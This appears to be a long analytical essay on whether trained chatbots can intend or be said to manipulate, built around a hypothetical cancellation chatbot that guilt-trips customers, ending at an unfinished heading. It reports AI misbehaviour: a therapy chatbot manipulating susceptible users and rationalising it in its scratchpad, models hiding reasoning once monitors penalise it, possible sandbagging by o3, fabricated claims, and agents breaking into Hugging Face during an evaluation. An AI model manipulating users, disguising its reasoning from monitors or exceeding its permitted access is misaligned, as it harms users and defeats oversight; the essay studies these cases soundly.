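- It may have a second reason. If guilt also brings better ratings, then guaranteeing that she stays removes only one of the two, as when Alice gets her tax deduction for free but still wants to help people.
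- It may have nothing to lose. Once the customer is certain to stay, guilt and honesty earn the same reward, and a real chatbot needn't break the tie in favour of honesty. This is where the second assumption of the equivalence proof matters.

One negative result is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. A company that wants to deny intent should have to show that the chatbot keeps using guilt under many different guarantees, including guarantees of other outcomes it might be after.

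None of this shows whether the chatbot intends to mislead anyone. An honest chatbot could also aim to keep a customer, just as both recommenders intended the user to watch. Suppose that, in the guilt-inducing reply, the chatbot falsely tells her that the staff will lose their jobs if she leaves. To find out whether it intends her to believe this, researchers have to guarantee the belief and leave open whether she stays. The notes could record that she already thinks jobs depend on her subscription. If the chatbot then drops the claim and tries something else, such as the price, it probably intended her belief as a means of keeping her. Researchers would again need a control, with a different belief in the notes, because the mention of jobs might make the chatbot drop the claim by reminding it that the claim is false.

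The chatbot might instead have learned only that customers stay after reading sentences about jobs. It would then intend her to stay without intending her to believe anything, just as a firefly might flash for food without knowing that the males are mistaken. The same could be true of Wen and colleagues' question-answering model, which may have aimed at a high score, or at nothing, even though its readers ended up with false beliefs.

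A chatbot might intend her to believe the claim without representing it as false. It would then intend a belief that happens to be false, as Louis killed someone who happened to be his uncle. To show that the chatbot intends to mislead her, we therefore need evidence of both what it represents as true and what it is trying to bring about.

### Three objections

A thermostat seems to meet the behavioural definition of intent. If the room is guaranteed to be at 20°C, the heating switches off, so by this definition the thermostat intended to warm the room. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may ascribe intent to a very broad range of systems, but answer that ascribing intent is more appropriate the better a system can be modelled as a rational agent. A thermostat fits that model poorly because it responds only to the temperature at its sensor. If someone holds a match under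 the sensor, the heating stays off while the room goes cold, which a person who wanted to be warm would notice.

This answer makes the definition less precise, since it doesn't settle how rational a system must be. But the thermostat doesn't seriously undermine the test's purpose. Its maker already knows what it responds to, and nobody would learn anything by calling that an intention. With a chatbot, nobody knows in advance whether its appeals to guilt depend on the customer's leaving, and finding out would help us predict what it would do if guilt stopped working.

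Another objection is that systems that can't foresee anything can pass the test. Many reinforcement learning systems are "model-free", which means that they learn by trial and error which actions lead to reward in which situations, but never learn to predict what an action will do. Ashton and Franklin argue that such a system can still intend an outcome, though it seems strange to say that it intends something it can't predict.

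Ashton and Franklin compare model-free learning with what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1, the fast and effortless kind of thinking, though they warn that psychologists dispute his division of thinking into two systems. People often act intentionally out of habit, without deliberating. Ashton and Franklin then draw on the legal philosopher Antony Duff, who proposed that a person acts with the intention of causing a result if she wants it, believes that her action might bring it about and acts because of that belief. They suggest that a system's reward can stand in for the want, and that its experience in training can stand in for the belief, because the system came to prefer the action after the action had brought about the result.

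They admit that this may be "stretching belief too far", and turn to another of Duff's formulations, by which an agent intends an effect if it would regard the action as a failure without that effect. Many learning systems can judge failure in something like this way, because they have a value function, which estimates how much reward is still to come. If that estimate drops sharply when the customer leaves, her leaving counts as a failure for the system.

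This argument is stronger when it relies on the value function than when it treats reward as a desire. Treating reward as a desire makes it too easy to find intent, because it assumes that the system wants whatever its builder rewarded. The first CoinRun agent's builders rewarded it for collecting coins, but it ran past them. Ashton and Franklin may recognise this problem, since they suggest that a model-free system may count as intentional only when considered together with the environment that trained it. But the distinction between intended and selected behaviour is meant to separate what belongs to the system from what belonged to its training environment. If intent belongs to the two together, every well-rewarded behaviour comes close to counting as intended.

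The objection may not apply to chatbots. "Model-free" describes a method of training, and a language model trained this way has already learned a great deal about people from their writing. In moving from "monkey" to "banana", GPT-4 at least seems to keep track of what has happened and what has to happen next. Ward and colleagues also cite a result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that a system which adapts nearly optimally to many changes must have learned an approximate causal model. If so, a system that passes the test under enough different guarantees must have a model of the world, however it was trained.

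The last objection is that intent comes in degrees, while the definition gives only a yes or a no. Suppose that the chatbot uses guilt on 60% of customers who may leave and 55% of those who are certain to stay. With enough conversations to show that the difference is real, the test would be positive, but most of the guilt evidently doesn't depend on whether the customer stays. The test would also be positive if the rate fell from 60% to 2%, although nearly all of the guilt would then seem to depend on it.

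*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proposes two numerical measures, one of an agent's agency and one called the intention quotient. They are meant to help assess, after an accident such as a collision involving a self-driving car, how strongly the system's behaviour suggests an intention to cause it. The method does this partly by generating variations on what happened and examining how the system would have acted in them.

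A graded measure suits language models, whose output is partly random and may mix habit with something more like planning. It would also let a builder compare two versions of a chatbot, or follow one version through training to see whether a habit of inducing guilt is turning into a way of keeping customers. Someone would still have to decide how large a drop justifies blame, because measurement cannot settle that.

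## What written reasoning and internal probes show about a model's motives

Testing a chatbot's intent through its behaviour takes many conversations and matched controls. Looking for the intent directly would be quicker. Many language models now write out their reasoning before they reply, so a company could check whether its cancellation chatbot ever writes "she'll stay if I make her feel guilty". *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares written reasoning to a person thinking out loud, which often gives some insight into how they reached an answer. It also notes that a model's written reasoning is often an inaccurate record of what happens inside it.

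### The therapy chatbot's reasons

Williams and colleagues trained one of their therapy chatbots with users of whom 10% were susceptible, and it learned to encourage only those users' bad habits. It wrote no reasoning during training. Afterwards, the researchers had it reason before replying, in a scratchpad that users couldn't see. They then compared its reasoning about two copies of the same user who differed only in their character traits.

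Reasoning almost never stopped the chatbot from encouraging a harmful habit. In the scratchpad, it nearly always justified the encouragement by appealing to the user's welfare. The researchers wrote some cases to make the habit as hard as possible to justify this way, but the chatbot still did so, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. It often expressed willingness to manipulate or deceive the user, supposedly for her own good. In rare cases, it gave a harmful motive without mentioning her welfare. It didn't state these intentions in its messages to users.

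Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", where RL stands for reinforcement learning. People engage in motivated reasoning when they build a case for a conclusion they already favour. For example, a man who wants a sports car may decide that it's the safe choice because it can accelerate out of danger.

The chatbot wrote in its scratchpad that it would manipulate the user, and then it did, which could be evidence of a plan. Training had not rewarded or penalised anything in the scratchpad, so it had given the chatbot no direct incentive to hide a motive there. The chatbot also seemed able to give the correct reasons for treating susceptible users differently, although it had not been explicitly trained to give them. Williams and colleagues say that if this reasoning reflects what produced the replies, it would seem to be evidence of intent in Ward and colleagues'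 sense.

Alternatively, the chatbot may have made up a justification for a reply that training had already made likely. It had learned the harmful replies without a scratchpad, so they can't originally have depended on one. When the researchers asked for its reasons only after it had replied, it also reliably rationalised the harmful replies. Williams and colleagues speculate that the chatbot learned to give users justifications for harmful choices and then started writing similar ones in the scratchpad.

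The chatbot's appeals to the user's welfare are better explained as justifications fitted to its encouragement than as the reasons for it. If welfare had been the reason, the encouragement should have stopped in the cases where it was hardest to defend on those grounds. Something else must have sustained it, but the scratchpad can't show whether that was the prospect of a good rating or a habit left by past ratings. Williams and colleagues discuss examples without counting them and draw no firm conclusion about what the chatbot intended.

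### Reasons that follow the reward

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, measured how motivated reasoning develops during training. They used the same small Llama model, but had it write out its reasoning throughout. In four of their five experiments, the model had to choose which of two options to recommend. The options were either a safe choice and a gamble, or a small reward now and a larger one later. They rewarded one of the two recommendations over ten rounds of training, then tested the model with a "constitution", a list of principles in its instructions that called for the opposite recommendation.

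As training went on, the model followed the constitution less, and a second language model rated its reasoning as increasingly motivated on a five-point scale. To check these ratings, one of the researchers rated 50 examples on the same scale and was within one point of the second model on 46 of them.

Researchers trained two copies of the same model, rewarding one for recommending safe options and the other for recommending gambles. Each learned to explain away principles that favoured the other choice, so the reasons it gave followed what the researchers had rewarded. A builder therefore can't assume that a model recommends caution because of the arguments it gives for caution.

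Howe and Carroll chose which behaviour to reward, so their results show what happens to reasoning when training and instructions conflict, not how often such conflicts arise. In the four experiments with recommendations, they asked the model what it believed the correct answer was before taking it through the principles, which may have encouraged rationalisation. A more direct prompt usually produced the same trend, though less smoothly.

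Their definition of motivated reasoning also assumes that the reasoner is working towards an outcome it desires, which is part of what a test of intent has to establish. The experiments show that training made one answer more likely and that the written reasoning favoured it. They do not show whether the model desired that answer, which was also a separate question for the first CoinRun agent.

Motivated reasoning can mislead a reader even if it accurately records the thinking behind a decision. A man choosing a sports car might write down every thought he had about it, and his diary would still make the purchase look more sensible than it was. This matters because companies use language models to check the reasoning of other models. In Howe and Carroll's experiments, a small monitoring model sometimes rejected an answer when it saw the answer alone, but approved it after reading the reasoning.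 A more capable monitor rarely made this mistake.

### How faithful written reasoning is

Written reasoning is faithful if its steps match the process that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) explains that researchers usually detect unfaithful reasoning through inconsistent behaviour. For example, if a model says "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, and "yes" again when asked the reverse, with a different argument each time, those arguments probably didn't determine its answers.

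Researchers can also add a hint to an exam question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B because of the remark, faithful reasoning would mention it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a more direct approach from earlier work on Anthropic's Claude models, in which researchers altered the reasoning by cutting it short, adding mistakes or rewording it. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't depend on the altered part. Ward and colleagues' behavioural test uses similar logic.

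Reasoning models, which produce long written reasoning before they answer, do better on these tests. *Lie to Me* summarises a comparison in which three early reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary models, although it tested only hints that invite the model to agree with someone. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* also found that reasoning models were generally more faithful, but "still not entirely faithful". Faithfulness also varies with the model and the task, so a good result on exam questions is weak evidence that a chatbot would write down why it was appealing to a customer's guilt.

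Even reasoning that appears faithful can leave out something important. *Lie to Me* cites work that separates faithfulness from "monitorability" for this reason. The cancellation chatbot might write in its reasoning that the customer has been with the company for years and that a personal tone would suit her. Both thoughts could have shaped its reply, but a monitor reading them wouldn't learn that the reply would make her feel guilty.

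Training on a model's written reasoning can make that reasoning less informative. Howe and Carroll cite research by Baker and others showing that models can learn to disguise their reasoning when training penalises its content. If a company found "make her feel guilty" in its chatbot's reasoning and penalised those words, the chatbot might stop writing them but still guilt-trip users.

Leaving the reasoning out of the reward avoids this problem but doesn't guarantee that the reasoning will be reliable. Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot wrote no reasoning during training, yet the reward for its replies still distorted the reasoning it wrote later.

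### What a probe detects

A probe examines a language model's internal activity instead of what it writes. As the model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers look for a pattern in these numbers that distinguishes, for example, honest replies from deceptive ones, then check for the same pattern when the model produces new replies.

Wen and colleagues tested a method that Monte MacDiarmid and others published in 2024. It needs only two examples. In both, someone asks the model whether it is a helpful AI. The answer is "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The researchers record the activations for each example in one of the model's middle layers and subtract:

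detector = activations for "no" − activations for "yes".

To score a new reply, researchers multiply each of the model's activations by the corresponding number in the detector and add up the results. A higher score means the model's internal state is more like the "no" example and less like the "yes" example.

MacDiarmid and colleagues tried this on a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. The detector had a 99.3% chance of ranking a randomly chosen flawed program above a randomly chosen sound one, compared with 50% for guessing. Wen and colleagues strengthened the method with a small neural network, tried many settings and kept the best result, but on their own RLHF-trained model the detector did little better than guessing.

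The builder's intent affects a probe only indirectly, through how the builder trains the model. To create a sleeper agent, researchers train a model to behave one way when a trigger is present and another way when it is absent. The model needs some internal difference to switch between the two, and a probe can detect it. Wen and colleagues rewarded their model for passing easy tests, which didn't teach it any such switch. *AI Deception* draws a related contrast between programmed deception, which has an explicit deceptive objective and a limited range of strategies, and unplanned deception, which arises from flaws in the data, the reward or the goals the model learns.

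Many probes rely on a similar switch in the model's instructions. For *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), researchers told a model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person, then had it make a factual statement, such as one about blue whales. In the default pair, the same opening words follow both instructions, so the main difference a probe can learn is the effect of the instruction. The paper concludes that its probes detect intent rather than particular content.

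The probes in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) detected that a model was working under deceptive instructions, even if its answer happened to be correct, but couldn't tell successful deception from failed deception. The paper suggests using such probes as "intent monitors", but the intent they would detect belongs first to whoever wrote the instructions. They might detect that a company told its chatbot to make customers feel guilty, but miss the same behaviour if the chatbot learned it from its reward.

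Some evidence suggests that probes can also detect deception nobody asked for. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) gave a 70-billion-parameter model a scenario and the relevant facts. Some prompts told it to deceive, while others only gave it an incentive to. A probe trained on the instructed cases was 89.3% accurate on the uninstructed ones, compared with 93.4% for a probe trained on uninstructed cases. These figures average the accuracy on honest and deceptive replies, so guessing would score 50%. But probes trained on instructed cases were poor at identifying the type of deception, correctly labelling only 16% of uninstructed fabrications and 39% of omissions.

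This result doesn't overturn Wen and colleagues' finding, because the incentive to deceive came from Luikham's prompts, not from training. Luikham's model also had the truth in its prompt whenever it deceived, while Wen and colleagues' model may not have represented its program as wrong. If so, it misled its evaluators without intending to, and a probe for deception had nothing to detect. But one failed probe can't establish this, since the model may have represented its errors in a form that the probe missed.

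Luikham also changed the model's activations directly to test whether the pattern found in deceptive replies helps cause them. The experiment used a small set of scenarios in which the model had made something up without being told to. Pushing the activations away from the pattern for instructed fabrication made 97% of these replies honest, as rated by a language model, compared with an average of 35% for random changes of the same size. The pattern therefore seems to help produce the fabrications, which a probe alone couldn't show. The experiment still doesn't show why the model fabricated, since a chatbot that invents job losses to keep a customer might share the pattern with one that invents them out of habit.

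### Inferring a motive after an incident

People who investigate a real incident usually have to combine several kinds of evidence, and they may still disagree. In the comments on *Why did my model do that*, a post on the forum LessWrong, researchers dispute whether benign explanations, such as confusion, are enough to explain why OpenAI's o3 model appeared to underperform deliberately on mathematics questions. One of the post's authors argues that the evidence against benign explanations is not very compelling, and cites counterfactual tests, which change the model's situation to see whether its behaviour changes.

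A larger case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, using about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning and over 70,000 messages and files. They inferred that the agents "seemed primarily motivated by" understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked. They held this view with some caution because they had relied heavily on often-unreliable AI models to analyse the records.

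The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, the evaluation organisation where Wijk and Cotra work, wants inquiries into serious incidents to cover this too. Otherwise, investigators may be able to say what a system was aiming at, but not whether its builder had rewarded that aim.

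## Whether manipulation requires an intention

Suppose a company tests its cancellation chatbot, reads its written reasoning, probes its activations and finds no sign that it intends anything. This would clear the chatbot of manipulating customers only if manipulation requires an intention, and philosophers disagree about whether it does. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), Robert Noggle leaves the question open and argues that online influence has made it more important. One of his examples is an algorithm that tries variations of an interface and keeps those that increase a targeted behaviour, much like an automated A/B test.

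Philosophers don't agree on what manipulation is in general, either. Noggle sorts most definitions into three rough families, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery or as pressure. A guilt trip is trickery if it makes the customer feel guiltier than she should, and pressure if it simply makes leaving unpleasant. Many of the definitions include the word "intentionally", and some require more. Claudia Mills wrote in 1995 that a manipulator offers bad reasons disguised as good ones and knows that they are bad. A chatbot that falsely tells a customer that her leaving will cost jobs would meet this condition only if it represented the claim as false. Other philosophers require only that the reason is actually bad.

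### Influence that someone hides on purpose

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives an influential definition that requires intention. It defines manipulating someone as influencing her decisions intentionally and covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. The influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. The paper was written after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a firm that critics accused of profiling voters and aiming advertisements at their "inner demons". If the accusation was true, people at the firm planned to influence voters in this way.

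Nobody has such a plan in the A/B test. The ticked box exploits inattention, since it works only on visitors who don't see it. Susser and colleagues think manipulation is distinctive because we feel "played" when we find out about it, and a visitor who discovers an unexpected charge on her card probably feels that way. But nobody set out to exploit her inattention, so by their definition nobody manipulated her. She has still lost money and some control over her own decision, and they consider the loss of control the deeper harm.

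The guilt-inducing chatbot raises a different problem, because people often notice when someone is trying to make them feel guilty. Susser and colleagues suspect that an obvious guilt trip is usually a failed attempt at a hidden one. Once the customer knows about the influence, she can take it into account like any other. If she sees what the chatbot is doing and stays anyway, the manipulation has, strictly speaking, failed, even though the company has kept her as a customer.

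Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, argues that this can't be right. He borrows an example from Anne Barnhill in which a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, until she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. This is manipulation even if the father hides nothing. Klenk also objects that whether someone is a manipulator shouldn't depend on whether the victim notices. If it did, victims might seem to have a duty to notice, and governments might find it easier to educate the public than to regulate companies.

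These are good objections to requiring covertness, but they don't show that manipulation can be unintentional. The father does want his daughter to feel guilty. A definition could require intention without requiring covertness, and the chatbot's guilt trips would then be manipulation whenever somebody intended them, however obvious they were.

### Borrowing the builder's intention

Someone who thinks that manipulation requires an intention can look for it in the builder. On this view, people who say that an algorithm manipulates them are speaking loosely, and its designers are the real manipulators. Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson discuss this view in Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a blog post about their paper "Manipulative Machines". The view works when a company instructs its chatbot to make customers feel guilty, since the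 chatbot is carrying out the company's plan.

It doesn't work for their imaginary engineer at Instagram, who builds an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements that will interest people, as measured by viewing time and clicks. After some training, the algorithm shows Americans of all political views extreme right-wing videos urging insurrection, and advertisements for guns. Some viewers like the videos, while others are repelled but can't stop watching. Something seems to have manipulated at least the second group, and perhaps led some of them to buy a gun, but the engineer only expected the algorithm to find things people were already interested in.

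A builder can intend an end without intending the means, so the engineer's intention that people keep watching doesn't show that the engineer intended the propaganda that kept them watching. Akbulut and colleagues' chatbot, for example, used fear and guilt without being asked to. Similarly, asking her staff to sell more doesn't mean a manager intends one of them to lie, although she may be at fault for not checking.

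A borrowed intention can also appear or disappear with little change for the customer. Suppose the company reads its chatbot's conversations on Monday evening, notices the guilt trips and leaves them in because it likes the figures. By Tuesday it is much closer to intending them. But customers get the same replies on both days, so it would be strange to say that the manipulation began overnight. The company just became more to blame for it.

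### Recklessness and carelessness

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the philosopher Marcia Baron argued in 2014 that manipulation does not require an intention to mislead. In her view, a manipulator need only intend to get the other person to do what the manipulator wants and be reckless about how to achieve it. The manipulator need not be aware of having this intention.

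Kate Manne's example of Joan supports the claim about awareness. Joan gives extravagant gifts to relatives she thinks pay her too little attention. The gifts seem to be a manipulative attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, although Joan doesn't consciously intend that. Noggle adds that it would be odd for a theory to imply that children can't be manipulative because they are too young to have complicated intentions, or that people stop being manipulative once manipulation becomes a habit.

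The natural explanation of Joan's gifts is that she has a wish she hasn't admitted to herself, so her case doesn't show that manipulation can happen without any intention. A chatbot with a fixed habit of making customers feel guilty for cancelling may have no such wish. Baron's account therefore helps more with the company than with the chatbot. The company certainly aims to keep its customers. If it knows that rewarding the chatbot for each customer kept may teach the chatbot unfair tactics, and does so anyway without good reason, it manipulates those customers through the chatbot, even if no one at the company thought of using guilt. The company is then responsible for the wrong, whether or not the chatbot intended anything.

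Recklessness normally means taking a risk that one knows about. Imagine two shops whose automated tests have picked the same page with the same ticked box. One owner knew that such tests often select tricks, and the other did not. On Baron's account, the first owner manipulates her visitors and the second apparently doesn't, although the visitors see identical pages and lose the same amount of money. It is odd for the visitors' complaint to depend on what the owner knew, though that may be the right way to judge the owners.

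Klenk's own definition avoids this difficulty. Someone acts manipulatively, he proposes, if she

- aims to get another person to do, think or feel something by some method, and
- disregards whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there may be for doing so.

A manipulator in this sense may want the best for the other person, who may have excellent reasons to do what the manipulator wants. The manipulator is careless because she didn't choose her method in order to reveal those reasons.

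To identify carelessness, Klenk suggests asking what the designers would have done otherwise. The meditation app Headspace, for example, sends its users messages called "Mindful Moments". Would its designers have used these messages even if they gave users no reason to be mindful? If they would, because the messages keep people using the app, then the messages are manipulative. (Klenk's manuscript has "no" as the incriminating answer, but this must be a slip, because his definition requires "yes".)

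Both shop owners fail this test, since the software would have kept the ticked box whatever the box revealed to visitors. In his Cardiff University post on A/B tests, Klenk uses a case like theirs against theories that say manipulation requires a nefarious intention. The company with the cancellation chatbot also fails if it rewards the chatbot for every customer it keeps and doesn't care how it keeps them.

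Klenk's definition is too broad. Suppose the winning page has no tricks and won because it states the delivery cost clearly. The software still kept the page for its score, and would have kept it even if it had revealed nothing. Taken literally, the definition implies that the owner is manipulating people by telling them what delivery costs. Similarly, a chatbot trained to keep customers would be an instrument of manipulation even when it fixed a billing error. Klenk accepts that a great deal of ordinary selling is manipulative in his sense, and answers that manipulation isn't always wrong. This is consistent, but the word "manipulative" then no longer distinguishes the hidden checkbox from the clearly stated price, a difference visitors would want to know about.

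Klenk also raises the possibility that machines can only influence people by manipulating them. He argues that most machines can't understand causes, let alone what makes one thing a reason for another. He wrote this before ChatGPT was released. A language model can now list a customer's reasons for leaving and for staying, whether or not it understands them, and a builder can reward it for doing so. His suggestion is therefore less persuasive for language models than for a recommender that only ranks videos.

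### An effect that explains the behaviour

Pepp and colleagues remove intention from the definition of manipulation. They begin with the idea that manipulation influences people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making, then offer a counterexample. Daniel has been sober for three months and has recently left a partner with whom he drank heavily. At dinner he notices a stranger who looks like his former partner, and he suddenly feels a strong desire to get drunk. The stranger has affected Daniel's desires without giving him any reasons, but she plainly hasn't manipulated him.

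They therefore add a condition: the behaviour must be there partly because it tends to influence people in this way. The stranger doesn't manipulate Daniel, because Daniel's reaction plays no part in why the stranger's face looks as it does. Instagram's algorithm shows propaganda partly because propaganda gets people to watch more than they would rationally have chosen to, so the algorithm does manipulate its viewers. The condition resembles Millikan's historical account of function.

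The condition also distinguishes the two web pages that Klenk's definition treats alike. The software kept both because they scored well, but they did so for different reasons. One page has the ticked box because visitors overlook it, while the other shows the delivery cost because visitors read it and find it useful. Similarly, training made the cancellation chatbot's guilt trips common because they work on people's feelings, and its repairs common because customers whose problems are solved have a reason to stay.

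This account covers intentional manipulation as a special case. A person who plans a guilt trip uses guilt because she expects it to work, and a trained chatbot may use guilt because it worked before. In both cases, the effect of the guilt helps to explain why it is used. The account can therefore also cover a chatbot that invents a new lie because it predicts the lie will keep a particular customer, even though training never selected that lie.

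The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites Pepp and colleagues for the view that manipulation in the full sense requires intent, while technologies manipulate in a looser sense. In their blog post, however, Pepp and colleagues treat the algorithm itself as the manipulator and reject the idea that calling it that is metaphorical or imprecise.

Pepp and colleagues conclude that calling the algorithm the manipulator does not excuse the company, because companies must take appropriate precautions before releasing potential manipulators. A customer could then complain that the company released the algorithm without enough care, even if none of its engineers wished her harm.

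### Chance acts and reliable ones

Carroll and colleagues argue that a definition of manipulation has problems whether or not it includes intent. If it does, researchers have to agree on how to measure intent and how much is enough, which makes intent a poor target for anyone trying to reduce manipulation. If it doesn't, the definition also covers a harmful trick that a system tried once, at random, during training.

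A definition might avoid both problems by requiring, instead of intent, that training has reliably selected the behaviour for its effect on the person. This handles accidents well. When the chatbot first produces a guilt trip at random, it isn't manipulation, because training hasn't selected it for its effect. It becomes manipulation only if training makes it common because it works.

The requirement is also easier to check, because it concerns the chatbot's history rather than what is going on inside it. The builder can compare how often the chatbot used guilt before and after training. The builder can also adapt Kasirzadeh and Evans' test for recommenders by retraining the chatbot in a simulation where guilt has no effect on customers, to see whether its use of guilt still increases.

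A/B tests raise a difficulty for this view. During a test, the software shows the ticked box to half of the visitors at random. These visitors are as likely to miss it as later ones, but its effectiveness can't be the reason it is on their page, since nobody knows yet that it works. On this view, the box manipulates people only after it has won the test. We could fairly say that the earlier visitors were subjects in a careless experiment, but they would probably be surprised to learn that their complaint is different from that of later visitors.

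The definition has a bigger gap when training uses a stand-in for people. Wen and colleagues' programming model misled human evaluators, but strictly speaking, training had selected its programs for their effect on automatic tests. RLHF usually rewards a chatbot through a reward model, so a definition that excluded stand-ins would miss much of what matters. It seems reasonable to extend the definition to selection for an effect on whatever the builder uses to represent people's judgement, since the builder chooses the stand-in for its resemblance to people.

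Copied behaviour is harder to classify. The language models that Chen and colleagues tested probably copied their deceptive designs from existing websites rather than learning them from shoppers' reactions. But some of the original websites presumably used those designs because they worked, so their effect on people may indirectly explain the copies. Whether the copies are manipulative depends on how far back the explanation may go, which the definition doesn't specify. The same question applies to the cancellation chatbot's guilt trips before its reward training.

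The definition might also count too many people as manipulators. A waiter who smiles more because smiling has earned him tips has a habit selected for its effect on customers, but he isn't manipulating anyone if the smile merely makes dinner pleasant. Excluding him requires specifying when an influence bypasses someone's judgement, and Noggle finds problems with every obvious way of doing so. Counting any appeal to feeling would include graphic warnings about smoking, while counting only influences that avoid conscious thought altogether would leave out guilt trips.

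Requiring selection therefore removes the need to measure intent, but people must still judge how an influence works. This is still an improvement, because they can examine a pre-ticked box or a guilt trip and argue about whether it gives a customer a good reason without first settling what a neural network intends. The definition would also need to cover planned behaviour, since a chatbot could devise a new trick that training had not selected.

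Another option is to judge manipulation by its resemblance to clear examples instead of by strict conditions, as Shlomo Cohen (2025) does in a book that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry discusses. Features that count towards manipulation include intending to work someone like a mechanism, exploiting her weaknesses, being opaque to her and affecting her in ways she doesn't want. The page with the ticked box has all of these features except the intention, so it would be a fairly clear case but not a perfect one. This view matches how people talk about such pages, but it would be hard to turn into a rule that a builder could use to know in advance what to avoid.

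### What makes it wrong

A customer may be able to tell that the company wronged her without knowing whether it manipulated her. Her easiest complaint is that she ended up worse off, which doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. But harm can't fully explain what is wrong with manipulation, because manipulation that benefits people can still seem wrong. A customer might be better off staying and still resent how the chatbot persuaded her.

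Many philosophers would say that manipulation interferes with the victim's autonomy. Sarah Buss objects that victims of manipulation still make their own choices. Her objection seems more convincing for a guilt-tripped customer who weighs her feelings and decides to stay than for a visitor who overlooks a pre-ticked box and never makes a choice about it.

Others find the wrong in how the manipulator treats people. Mills writes that a manipulator sees reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason can work as well as a good one. This fairly describes a company that rewards a chatbot for each customer it keeps. The optimiser has no attitude towards anybody, but the company chose to have it look for whatever moves people, and that choice can be disrespectful even if the company had no particular lever in mind. Massimo Renzo's version is more demanding, because it holds that manipulators intentionally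 turn our ability to respond to reasons against us for their own purposes. By that standard, a company that never thought of using guilt hasn't wronged its customers in this way.

Sophie Gibert denies that manipulation is wrong in itself. She argues that when it is wrong, it is wrong because it violates some other right. On this view, the visitor to the shop can complain that the shop took her money for something she hadn't knowingly agreed to buy. It doesn't matter whether the page manipulated her, the owner did, or nobody did. The customer who hears that jobs depend on her can complain that the company's chatbot told her something false.

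Gibert's approach is attractive for AI because it avoids most of the argument about intention. Its weakness is that someone has to name the right that was violated in every case. If the chatbot only tells a customer, truthfully, that the team will be sad to see her go, it has not lied to her or taken anything without her agreement, so it is hard to say what right it has violated. Yet if training has made the chatbot repeat the remark to every departing customer because it makes them reluctant to leave, her only accurate complaint may be that it manipulated her.

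## What the builder knew, and what the law requires

A customer who can't show that a chatbot manipulated her may still have a good claim against the company that built it. Courts have long had to decide how much to blame someone who caused harm without wanting to, and they often consider what that person knew or should have known.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, start from the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law, which ranks four states of mind: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Some laws also impose strict liability, which requires no fault at all. For a company that rewards its cancellation chatbot for each customer kept, the five would look like this:

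- **Purpose:** The company wants the chatbot to make customers feel guilty.
- **Knowledge:** The company doesn't particularly want guilt trips, but it is practically certain that the chatbot uses them and runs it anyway.
- **Recklessness:** The company is aware of a substantial risk of guilt trips and takes it without good reason.
- **Negligence:** The company is unaware of the risk, but a reasonable company would have noticed it.
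- **Strict liability:** The company took every reasonable precaution and must still pay for the harm.

Ward and colleagues' formal definition of intent excludes side effects that an agent merely foresees. American tort law, which covers claims for compensation, is stricter. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, cite a standard summary of that law, the Second Restatement of Torts. Under its rule, if someone acts knowing that a result is substantially certain, courts treat him as if he had desired it. The rule applies even to someone who bombs a plane only to collect the insurance on it.

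The rule works less well for large numbers of people. A company building a long motorway can be almost certain that some worker will be hurt, but nobody would say that the company hurt him intentionally. The Third Restatement therefore recommends applying the rule only when the harm is substantially certain to reach a particular person or a small group. Similarly, a chatbot company with millions of users may be sure that its product will harm somebody without knowing whom, which supports a charge of recklessness or negligence better than one of intent.

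### Finding out after the launch

A company's fault can grow while its chatbot stays the same. Suppose the company launches the chatbot in January after ordinary tests, and nobody there has considered that it might guilt-trip users. In March, an employee reads 200 conversations and finds guilt trips in 60 of them. In April, customers complain. In May, a manager sees that the guilt trips keep customers from leaving and decides to leave the chatbot running.

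In January the company was negligent at most. Whether it was negligent depends on what a reasonable builder would have known, which changes as researchers publish. Williams and colleagues showed in 2024 that training on simulated thumbs-up can teach a chatbot to target a susceptible minority of users, so that outcome is now harder to call unforeseeable. Publication alone doesn't make a company reckless, though, because the company itself must have been aware of the risk. An email in which its engineers discuss the study would be much stronger evidence of that awareness than the study itself.

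By March the company knows. Because it keeps running the chatbot, its innocence in January is no defence against a claim by a customer whom the chatbot guilt-trips in June. It is entitled to a reasonable time to confirm and fix the problem, and it may have a good reason not to switch the chatbot off at once, for example if customers would then have no way to cancel. By May it has neither excuse, and the manager has chosen to keep customers by making them feel guilty, which is very close to purpose.

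American courts can treat a company as knowing a fact if it thought the fact highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it, so never reading the conversations is a poor way to avoid liability. This rule doesn't cover a company that never thought to check, but failing to check can itself be negligent.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

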